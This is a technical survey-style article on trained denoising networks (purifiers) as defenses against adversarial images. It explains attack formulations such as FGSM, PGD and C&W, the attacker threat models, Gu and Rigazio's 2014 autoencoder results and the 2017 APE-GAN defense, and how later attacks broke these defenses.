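# Trained denoising networks as a defense against adversarial images: APE-GAN, guided denoisers and their successors

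## What a purifier is and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too faintly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Two research groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, described such images in 2013.

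A purifier, one of the older defenses, is a separate neural network that cleans a possibly attacked picture before the classifier labels it. Since 2014 researchers have trained such networks on pairs of pictures, with the attacked version as the input and the clean original as the target. The method resembles ordinary photo denoising, in which a network learns to remove camera grain. Unlike the grain, however, an attack can change in response to the denoiser, because an attacker can study the network and choose a different perturbation. Any figure for how well a purifier works therefore depends on what the attacker knew.

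### Measuring the change

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial image as an altered image that the classifier labels differently from the original but a human annotator labels the same. The annotator's judgment is hard to put into a formula, so in practice researchers limit the size of the change and assume that a small enough change doesn't affect the true label.

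*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual ways of measuring the size of a change to an image. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, treated as lists of numbers. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

A color photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, a Google classifier that appears in many purifier experiments, has 89,401 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, which makes 268,203 values in total, all integers from 0 to 255. If the attacker may change each value by at most 4, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Changing every value by the full 4 gives an L∞ distance of 4/255, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, an L0 distance of 89,401 and an L2 distance of about 8.1. By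 contrast, turning one pixel of a greyscale picture from black to white gives L0, L2 and L∞ distances of 1, which is the largest possible L∞ distance.

Most purifier experiments limit the L∞ distance, and this limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) tested budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) drew its training budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Budgets on small pictures are often far larger. *APE-GAN* used 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten classes. These budgets are more than 76/255 and 25/255. The MNIST budget is more reasonable than it looks because the digits are nearly pure black and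 white. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that people read them easily through changes of about that size.

Researchers use these limits for convenience. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker may not care whether the change is small. They justify using them by arguing that a system that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a looser one.

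Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for why such small changes work needs only a linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the budget stays at ε.

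### Three attacks

All three attacks below use the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise or lower some quantity. That quantity is usually the loss J(x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

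The attack moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the most damaging change the budget allows. Real classifiers are only roughly linear, but that is close enough for the attack to work. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple MNIST classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger one to 89.4%.

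Projected gradient descent (PGD) maximizes the same loss under the same budget, in many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each pixel back to within ε of the original whenever a step has carried it too far. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, the path can follow the bends in the loss that a single step ignores. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is evidence from experiments on small pictures and not a proof, but PGD became the standard test. (In the paper by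 Liao and colleagues the same three letters stand for "pixel guided denoiser", a kind of purifier.)

Carlini and Wagner's attack, the C&W attack, turns the problem around. Instead of doing the most damage within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label t of the attacker's choosing:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

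The first term keeps the picture close to the original. In the second, Z(x')_i is the classifier's raw score for class i, before the final layer converts scores into probabilities. This term falls as the score for class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. The constant κ sets how large a lead class t must have. At κ = 0 any lead is enough, and higher values give pictures that the classifier mislabels with more confidence and that more often fool other classifiers. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds it by binary search. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of that search, each with 10,000 optimization steps, when they compared versions of the attack, which makes the method far slower than FGSM.

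Adversarial changes can be tiny. In an extreme case, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to fool Inception v3. Saving the image can affect changes this small, because the file stores pixel values as whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to integers and repaired any that no longer fooled the classifier. Shen and colleagues left theirs unrounded because rounding badly weakened the attack. If rounding could spoil an attack, it was reasonable to hope that a trained network could do so more thoroughly.

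The measure of a defense also depends on the attack. For FGSM or PGD, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The C&W attack has no fixed budget and nearly always succeeds eventually, so the measure is the average distance it needed. Both measures overstate the strength of the defense if the attack was weak. A robust accuracy of 70% means that one particular attack failed on 70% of the images, and a better attack may lower that figure.

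### The purifier and its training

Write D for the purifier and f for the classifier it protects, the target classifier. Together they form a pipeline, f(D(x)), which takes a picture and returns a label just as f alone did. In its plainest form, training looks for the D that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert D(x_k^{*}) - x_k \rVert$$

where x_k is a clean image, x_k* its attacked version, and the bars stand for some pixel-by-pixel distance. Liao and colleagues used the sum of absolute differences for their basic denoiser, and Shen and colleagues the mean squared difference together with a second term.

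The weakness of this formula is that it averages over a fixed list of attacked images. Liao and colleagues prepared theirs in advance, making 210,000 images by running FGSM and a multi-step version of it on three classifiers, singly and in combination. D did not yet exist, so none of those attacks took account of it. A low average shows that D undoes the kinds of attack on the list, but not how badly D could fail on an image that someone finds within the same budget once D is in place. Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on a different objective, which replaces the fixed image with a maximum over all the changes the budget allows, and later researchers extended that approach to purifiers.

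Even so, purifiers had considerable advantages. The owner of a classifier could leave it unchanged, and training took relatively little data and computation. Liao and colleagues started from 30,000 clean images and needed fewer than 30 passes through the attacked set. They compared this with ensemble adversarial training, then the leading defense for large images, which trains the classifier itself on images attacked using several other networks. That method had taken all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and about 200 passes. They argued that this was because removing a perturbation is much easier to learn than classifying and resisting attack at once.

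One purifier might also protect several classifiers. Shen and colleagues trained one purifier per dataset, without needing the design or weights of the classifier it would protect, and tested the CIFAR-10 purifier with three classifiers. Liao and colleagues trained a purifier around Inception v3 and then used it with ResNet, which has a different design. With perturbations of up to 16/255, it raised ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% achieved with a purifier trained around ResNet itself. The attacked images in that comparison were generated using Inception v3, though, so the test shows that the purifier works with another classifier but not whether ResNet could withstand an attack aimed at it.

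Purifiers trained on pairs of attacked and clean images are closely related to defenses trained only on clean images, such as Defense-GAN and MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017). These defenses learn what ordinary images look like and move any input closer to that, so they do not depend on a list of known attacks, but they are also not trained to remove an attack.

### Four attackers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) sorts attackers by what they know about a defense. Carlini and Wagner designed the scheme for detectors, networks that flag and reject attacked images, but it applies to purifiers with little change.

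The oblivious attacker knows the classifier's weights but does not know that a purifier exists. The attacker therefore computes the attack on f alone, without accounting for D, which then processes the image.

A transfer attack uses images made to fool a model other than the target. It works because images that fool one classifier often fool another, although Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report that the share that transfers ranges from a few percent to nearly all. Transferred attacks can be much weaker. In Liao and colleagues' tests at a perturbation size of 16/255, undefended Inception v3 labeled 14.4% of images correctly when the attacks were made using Inception v3 itself, and 41.0% when they were made using its successor, Inception v4.

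An attacker who knows how the defender built the purifier but lacks its weights can train a copy and attack that. To make this hard, Meng and Chen trained several of MagNet's cleaning networks and picked one at random for use. Accuracy under the C&W attack was zero when the attacker knew the network and 80% when the attacker did not. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, then trained 32 such networks of their own and searched for images that would fool them all. These images fooled the defender's separate networks 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, so hiding the weights gave little protection.

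A white-box attacker has the weights of both networks. Because D is a neural network, gradients pass through it as they do through f, so the attacker can use the existing attacks by replacing f(x) with f(D(x)) in the formulas above. FGSM then moves each pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's loss on the purified image, and the C&W attack looks for the smallest change that still fools the classifier after purification.

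Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, to decide how much of this knowledge a defender should assume. Under this rule, the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. The only secret should be something like a key, which the owner can replace easily and nobody can extract by querying the system. A purifier's weights make a poor key because replacing them takes a new training run, and the MagNet result suggests that an attacker may not need them. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum, but several designers of purifiers disagreed.

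The early papers' terms obscure much of this. Shen and colleagues call their tests "white-box" because the attacker has complete access to the target model, meaning the classifier but not the purifier. Liao and colleagues also report "white-box" results, but add in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call these attacks oblivious. Others use different terms for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defense. Meng and Chen write "blackbox", as does *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022), while *Gradient Similarity* (2018) uses "grey-box". Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, still found the field's threat models hard to compare after nearly a decade of work. Strictly, an attack on a purifier is white-box only if the attacker knows the weights of both the purifier and the classifier. The label in a results table is a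 poor guide to this, so it is safer to check whether the gradients were computed on f(x) or on f(D(x)).

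## Denoising autoencoders and the flaw found in 2014

Liao and colleagues credit Gu and Rigazio as the first to propose denoising autoencoders as a defense. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio reported that their autoencoder undid nearly all the damage from attacks computed against the classifier alone. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, they needed smaller changes to the image than when they attacked the classifier with no autoencoder.

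An autoencoder is a network that reproduces its input, usually after passing it through a narrow middle layer that forces the network to keep only the main features. A denoising autoencoder, which Pascal Vincent and colleagues introduced in 2008, receives a corrupted input and must return the clean original.

### The attack and the distortion measure

Gu and Rigazio trained four classifiers on the MNIST digits, which are images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values between 0 and 1. Two were plain networks with two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. The third, AE400-10, had a classification layer on top of a 400-unit autoencoder. The fourth was a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Their error rates on clean test digits ranged from 0.9% to 2.0%.

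The attack came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a chosen wrong label l, it looks for the perturbation r that minimizes

$$c\,\lVert r \rVert_2 + L(x + r,\, l)$$

while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. L is the classifier's loss for label l, and c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the best c for each image. Gu and Rigazio saved computation by using a single c for each classifier, chosen to keep the perturbations as small as possible while still fooling the classifier more than 99% of the time. Their averages are therefore approximations, probably somewhat above the true minimum.

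They reported the size of the perturbations as average distortion, which Szegedy and colleagues define as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

with n = 784. This is the L2 distance divided by 28, and it can be read as the typical change to one pixel. Gu and Rigazio's own formula lacks the square root, but that is almost certainly a slip. Their four classifiers had distortions of 0.084 to 0.098, close to the 0.058 to 0.086 that Szegedy and colleagues found for similar networks. Without the root, 0.084 would mean a typical change of 0.29 per pixel, more than three times the largest of those earlier values. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reran the original attack on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and found a mean of 0.089, against Gu and Rigazio's 0.087.

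They chose this measure because they believed that every feed-forward network has adversarial images. If so, a defense could only enlarge the smallest successful perturbation, ideally enough for a person to notice it.

### Cleaning the digits

Before training a purifier, Gu and Rigazio tried blur and random noise. They had assumed that the "blind spots" around a correctly labeled image, where the classifier goes wrong, were small enough that a small random change would move an attacked image out of them. The wider of two blurs cut the convolutional network's error on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. No amount of blur or noise brought the error on attacked digits close to the clean error rate, and they concluded that the blind spots were fairly large.

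The autoencoder, with layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units, did far better. Gu and Rigazio trained it to turn attacked digits into the clean originals and to return clean digits unchanged, so that it would do little harm when there was no attack. They trained four autoencoders, each on the attacks against a different classifier, and tried each one with every classifier on test digits not used in training. The table gives the error rates on attacked digits after cleaning. Without an autoencoder, the error rates were all close to 100%.

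| Attacks used to train the autoencoder | Error of 100-100-10 | Error of 200-200-10 | Error of AE400-10 | Error of the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against 100-100-10 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Against 200-200-10 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Against AE400-10 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| Against the convolutional network | 5.2% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 2.6% |

An autoencoder trained on attacks against the same classifier brought the error to within two percentage points of the clean rate. The error was higher when the autoencoder was trained on attacks against the convolutional network and tested on attacks against one of the other three, or the reverse, but even the worst pairing, at 9.2%, removed about nine-tenths of the errors. Error rates on clean digits rose by about 0.3 points at most. All the attacks came from one algorithm, however, so the table is evidence that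 the cleaning carries over from one network to another, but not that it works on other kinds of attack.

Gu and Rigazio also trained a denoising autoencoder without attacked images, by adding independent Gaussian noise to each pixel. Depending on the classifier, the error on attacked digits was 4.9% to 11.5% with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and 10.0% to 16.3% with 0.5. They took the success of both kinds of autoencoder as a sign that adversarial perturbations have a simple structure that a network can easily learn to remove. Denoisers trained on Gaussian noise later became the basis of defenses with mathematical guarantees.

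### Attacking the stacked network

An autoencoder followed by a classifier is itself a feed-forward network, so Gu and Rigazio ran the same attack on the two combined. This was the first demonstration that an attacker can treat a purifier and its classifier as one network.

The attack succeeded with much smaller perturbations than before. For the 100-100-10 network, average distortion fell from 0.084 to 0.049, or from about 21 to 12 gray levels on a scale of 255. For the convolutional network, it fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Across the four classifiers, the drop was between 41% and 60%. The convolutional pipeline had the lowest error on clean digits, 1.1%, but was also the easiest to attack. Gu and Rigazio report that the autoencoders trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness, but give no distortion figures for them.

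Gu and Rigazio suggested, as "one possible explanation", that the autoencoder is trained without knowledge of the classification goal and so has more blind spots with respect to that goal. Its training loss treats errors in all pixels alike, whether or not they affect the label, so the errors that remain may fall where the classifier is most sensitive. The loss also doesn't directly limit how sharply the autoencoder's output changes for inputs that lie between the training images. If the autoencoder magnifies a small change that matters to the classifier, an attacker can succeed with a smaller change to the image. For the autoencoders trained on noise, Gu and Rigazio blamed imperfect training instead.

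They did not test this explanation. To do so, they would have had to train the autoencoder taking the classifier's objective into account, then attack the stack again. Later evidence suggests that the explanation is at best incomplete. Liao and colleagues used the classifier to train their guided denoiser, yet Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, still reduced its accuracy to 0% by attacking the denoiser and classifier together.

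Adding a purifier does not always make a classifier easier to fool. When Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN together with its classifier on MNIST, the average L2 distance rose slightly, from 2.04 without APE-GAN to 2.17 with it. In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) put a simple autoencoder in front of standard classifiers and computed every white-box attack through both networks. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 20/255 rose from 30.6% to 71.2%. They argue that autoencoders rely on features that are harder to attack because their training uses no class labels. The benefit disappeared under stronger attacks, with accuracy of only 2.5% at 80/255 and 0.6% on CIFAR-10 at 10/255. The drop in distortion that Gu and Rigazio measured seems to depend on the purifier, but attacks through the pipeline succeeded in all of these experiments.

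### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio concluded that the problem lay in how people trained networks and that adding another network in front would not solve it. They proposed the Deep Contractive Network, an ordinary classifier with no purifier. Its training loss includes a smoothness penalty that discourages the output from changing quickly when the input changes.

They took the idea from the contractive autoencoder, which Salah Rifai and colleagues had introduced in 2011. Ideally, they wrote, training would minimize the following quantity, added up over all the training images:

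$$L(y, t) + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \right\rVert$$

where y is the network's output for the image x and t is the correct answer. The fraction is the Jacobian, a table showing how strongly each output responds to each pixel, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constant λ sets how much smoothness counts against accuracy. Computing this penalty for the whole network was too expensive, so they penalized each layer separately:

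$$L(y, t) + \lambda_1 \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_1}{\partial x} \right\rVert + \lambda_2 \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1} \right\rVert + \dots + \lambda_{H+1} \left\lVert \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_H} \right\rVert$$

Here h_1 and h_2 are the outputs of the first and second hidden layers, and H is the number of hidden layers. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so its norm is at most the product of their norms. Keeping every layer smooth therefore keeps the network smooth. But the shortcut is stricter than necessary, since a network can be smooth overall even if some of its layers are not. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that it limits what the network can learn.

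| Classifier | Distortion, unprotected | Distortion, with autoencoder | Distortion, with smoothness penalty | Clean error, unprotected | Clean error, with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 200-200-10 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| AE400-10 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

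The penalty raised the distortion by 27% for the 100-100-10 network, the best case, and by 8% for AE400-10, but the attack still fooled the classifiers on every image. Adding Gaussian noise to the input and hidden layers of the 200-200-10 network during training gave much of the same gain with less computation. The noise raised that network's distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty, with the same clean error. Combining the penalty with noise on the input alone gave 0.108. Gu and Rigazio applied the penalty only to classifiers without a purifier, so they did not test whether it could repair a stacked network.

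Later researchers kept the idea of penalizing sensitivity but changed the penalty. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) argued that the layer-wise penalty was hard to compute for wide layers and tended to lower test accuracy. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) penalized the Jacobian of the network's output directly, which is close to the objective that Gu and Rigazio had found too computationally demanding. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a related penalty on clean ImageNet photographs made an image classifier nearly as robust as the best adversarial training did, with 60% of the computation. *DREG* (2026) again penalizes each layer separately, but weights the penalty by how strongly each unit responds to small changes in its input.

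### How later researchers used the finding

Goodfellow and colleagues cited the study in 2014 as one of the "first steps" toward resistant models, but added that no such model yet matched the best accuracy on clean images. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that the autoencoders removed much of the adversarial noise but that attackers could evade the stacked network. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) also noted that attacks with small distortions remained possible.

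The designers of the next purifiers made less use of Gu and Rigazio's study. Shen and colleagues did not cite it in 2017, when they presented cleaning with a trained network as "a new perspective". Liao and colleagues cited it but did not mention the flaw. They listed the autoencoder among earlier preprocessing defenses and remarked that the experiments had used only the relatively simple MNIST digits. They placed the Deep Contractive Network, which they called the "deep contrastive network", among defenses that make attacks harder to compute without removing the underlying weakness. Meng and Chen did not cite the study either, but they made the same point about MagNet, that an attacker who knows its weights can treat defense and classifier as one "composite classifier".

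The papers that broke these purifiers do not cite the 2014 result either: Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper on MagNet and APE-GAN, and Athalye and Carlini's 2018 note.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) repeated the warning that stacking can make a network more vulnerable, and added that many stronger attacks had appeared since Gu and Rigazio tested their remedy. Two 2019 reviews, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, focused on the smoothness penalty when describing the study.

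In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) grouped Gu and Rigazio with designers who had assumed an oblivious attacker. They credited "later work" with showing that simple changes to existing attacks would break such defenses, although Gu and Rigazio had found this flaw themselves in 2014. Vaishnavi and colleagues then trained an autoencoder against attacks on the whole pipeline, a step that Gu and Rigazio's call for end-to-end training had pointed toward.

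## APE-GAN, proposed and broken in 2017

In July 2017, three years after Gu and Rigazio's experiments, Shen and colleagues returned to the idea of cleaning attacked images with a trained network, adding a second network to check the result. Their purifier, APE-GAN (short for "adversarial perturbation elimination with GAN"), cut error rates sharply on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In November, Carlini and Wagner attacked the purifier and classifier together on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and succeeded on every image they tried.

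### A generator that takes attacked images

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014, is a pair of networks with opposing goals. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator returns the probability that a picture is real, meaning that it comes from the training set. Training pushes the discriminator to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the generator to make pictures that the discriminator rates as real.

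Shen and colleagues gave the generator attacked pictures instead of random numbers, and it outputs cleaned ones. The discriminator, which is used only during training, compares the cleaned pictures with clean originals. After training, the generator G cleans each input x before it reaches the classifier f, so the pipeline is f(G(x)).

They argued that a GAN was suitable because its ideal end point, where generated pictures have the same distribution as real ones, is also what removing a perturbation requires. But matching the distribution is not enough. If 3s and 7s were equally common, a generator that turned every attacked 3 into a perfect 7 and every attacked 7 into a perfect 3 would match the distribution of clean digits exactly, and the classifier would get all of them wrong. Each cleaned picture must also be tied to its own original, which APE-GAN does with a pixel-by-pixel error. In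 practice, GANs also often fall short of the ideal end point, according to the GAN tutorial for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks.

The generator is small, with four layers for MNIST. The first two are convolutional layers with 64 and 128 filters, and each halves the width and height, from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14 and then to 7 by 7. Two "deconvolutional" layers then double the width and height in turn, back to 28 by 28, and a final function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 generator has the same layers, with three color channels instead of one. The ImageNet generator takes pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and has a third layer of each kind, so its smallest grid is 32 by 32. The discriminator has three convolutional layers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, and it outputs a single number between 0 and 1.

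Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder compressed 784 pixels into a layer of 128 units, so it had to discard detail. APE-GAN's middle layer for the same digits holds 7 × 7 × 128 = 6,272 values, eight times the number of pixels. The layer's grid is coarser than the image's, but the design does not force the network to discard anything, so whatever APE-GAN removes is a result of its training.

### One training step

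A training step on MNIST starts with 64 clean digits. FGSM attacks each one with a budget of 0.3, which gives 64 pairs of attacked and clean images. The generator cleans the attacked images, and the discriminator rates the originals and the cleaned images. The training program then adjusts the discriminator's weights once, then the generator's twice.

Shen and colleagues chose two generator updates because the discriminator's task is easier and it tends to learn faster. If it learns so much faster that its loss falls to zero, its ratings give the generator little information about which changes would help.

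Write R(x) for the discriminator's rating, the probability that x is a clean original. For a clean picture X and its attacked version X*, the generator's loss is

$$\ell_G = 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\big(X_{i,j} - G(X^{*})_{i,j}\big)^2 \;+\; 0.3 \cdot \big[1 - \log R(G(X^{*}))\big]$$

where W and H are the picture's width and height. The first term is the mean squared pixel error. The second falls as the discriminator becomes more convinced that the cleaned picture is an original, and the 1 in it is a constant with no effect on training. Shen and colleagues also define a third term, which penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, but they give no weight for it.

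The adversarial term can be larger than the pixel error in the training loss, even though their weights are 0.3 and 0.7. FGSM at 0.3 changes no pixel by more than 0.3, so even before any cleaning the mean squared error is at most 0.09 and adds at most 0.063 to the loss. When the discriminator rates a cleaned picture at 0.5, the adversarial term adds 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21, leaving out the constant. These figures do not settle which term mattered more, because training depends on how quickly each term changes rather than how large it is. The published results do not include a version trained on pixel error alone, which would have settled the question.

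The discriminator's loss, as printed in the paper, is wrong:

$$\ell_R = -\big[\log R(X) + \log R(G(X^{*}))\big]$$

The program minimizes this quantity, and it is smallest when R equals 1 for both pictures. A discriminator that rated everything at 0.99 would have a loss of only 0.02. One that did its job well, with 0.9 for the original and 0.2 for the cleaned picture, would have a loss of 1.71. The working form is

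$$\ell_R = -\big[\log R(X) + \log\big(1 - R(G(X^{*}))\big)\big]$$

Now the good discriminator has a loss of 0.33, and the one that calls everything real has a loss of 4.6. The corrected loss is the standard GAN objective, as given in PyTorch's tutorial on DCGAN, the convolutional design on which Shen and colleagues based theirs. They quote this objective correctly in their background section. Their formula for the contest between the two networks also has the right sign, with log R(G(X*)) subtracted, so the printed loss is most likely a misprint.

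Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, placed an APE-GAN-style network in front of classifiers that recognize actions in video. They too wrote the objective with a minus sign, as log R(X) − log R(G(X*)). It pushes the discriminator in the right direction, but unlike the standard form, which never exceeds zero, it has no upper limit, because −log R(G(X*)) keeps growing as R(G(X*)) approaches zero.

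If training had used the printed loss, the discriminator would soon have rated every picture as an original. Its ratings would then have given the generator almost no guidance, and APE-GAN would have become an ordinary denoiser trained on pixel error. It might still have cleaned pictures fairly well.

Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN for two passes through the MNIST training set, or about 1,900 steps, and ten passes through CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they made 30 passes through a random sample of 50,000 photographs, in batches of 16. They generated every attacked training picture with FGSM, using one perturbation size per dataset: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 8/255 for ImageNet. FGSM uses a classifier's gradient, so generating these pictures required a classifier, though not necessarily the target one.

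### Error rates without an attack on the generator

The table shows the classifiers' error rates under FGSM, at the perturbation budgets used in training, and under the L2 version of the C&W attack. Shen and colleagues also tested attack types and strengths not used in training, with mixed results.

| Dataset | Attack | Error on clean pictures, no purifier | Error under attack, no purifier | Error under attack, with APE-GAN |
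|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, 0.3 | 0.8% | 96.3% | 2.8% |
| MNIST | C&W | under 1% | 100.0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.1 | 9.9% | 77.8% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 20.2% | 100.0% | 30.5% |
| ImageNet | FGSM, 8/255 | 22.9% | 72.9% | 40.1% |
| ImageNet | C&W | 22.9% | 99.7% | 26.1% |

The two CIFAR-10 rows have very different clean error rates because they come from different classifiers. For the C&W attack, Shen and colleagues used a network that Carlini had supplied, despite its high error, to make their results comparable with the earlier ones.

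On MNIST, APE-GAN undid nearly all of the damage. On ImageNet, it undid about two-thirds of the damage from FGSM, and the classifier still mislabeled two photographs in five. Some of the improvement on ImageNet may have come from resizing rather than from the generator. APE-GAN handles photographs at 256 by 256 pixels and Inception v3 takes them at 299 by 299, so they had to be resized before classification. Resizing blends neighboring pixels, which can weaken a perturbation by itself, and the published error rates do not separate the two effects.

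The C&W results are probably weaker evidence for APE-GAN than the FGSM results, although they look the most impressive. C&W fooled the undefended classifiers almost every time, and APE-GAN brought the error on ImageNet to within about three percentage points of the clean rate. But Shen and colleagues ran the attack with κ = 0, which produces images just across the boundary between two labels, and almost any disturbance can push them back. FGSM, which changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, fooled fewer images, but more of its damage remained after cleaning on ImageNet, where the same classifier faced both attacks.

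APE-GAN raised the error on clean pictures only slightly, from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST, from 9.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 24.0% on ImageNet. The increase could have been larger, because the objective for APE-GAN's generator contains only attacked inputs, whereas Gu and Rigazio had trained their autoencoder to return clean digits unchanged. On pictures with random Gaussian noise, APE-GAN lowered the error slightly on all three datasets, for example from 11.3% to 10.7% on CIFAR-10. The noise there had a standard deviation of about 0.22, more than twice the FGSM budget, but it had raised the undefended classifier's error by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 68 for FGSM. The direction of a change, which an attacker can choose, evidently matters far more than its size.

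### Combining it with adversarial training

Shen and colleagues also tested APE-GAN in front of classifiers that had their own defense, adversarial training, which is further training on attacked images with their correct labels. They used FGSM and a two-step version of it.

| Dataset | Attack | Error with adversarial training alone | Error with adversarial training and APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
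| MNIST | One step of 0.3 | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| MNIST | One step of 0.2 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| MNIST | Two steps of 0.1 | 32.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | One step of 0.1 | 12.2% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | One step of 0.2 | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two steps of 0.1 | 72.6% | 26.5% |

When adversarial training was the only defense, an attack with two steps of 0.1 caused nine times as many errors on MNIST as one step of 0.2, and almost twice as many on CIFAR-10, even though it can't move any pixel further. The training had evidently made the classifiers resistant to a single step but not much more. With APE-GAN in front of the classifiers, the second step added less than one percentage point of error on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the two-step attack caused fewer errors than the single step of 0.2.

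Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that the defenses work well together. But on CIFAR-10, adding APE-GAN to the adversarially trained classifier nearly doubled its error under a single-step attack of size 0.1, the same attack APE-GAN was trained on. The combined error of 23.7% was close to the 26.4% for APE-GAN with the ordinary classifier, so most of the benefit of adversarial training was lost.

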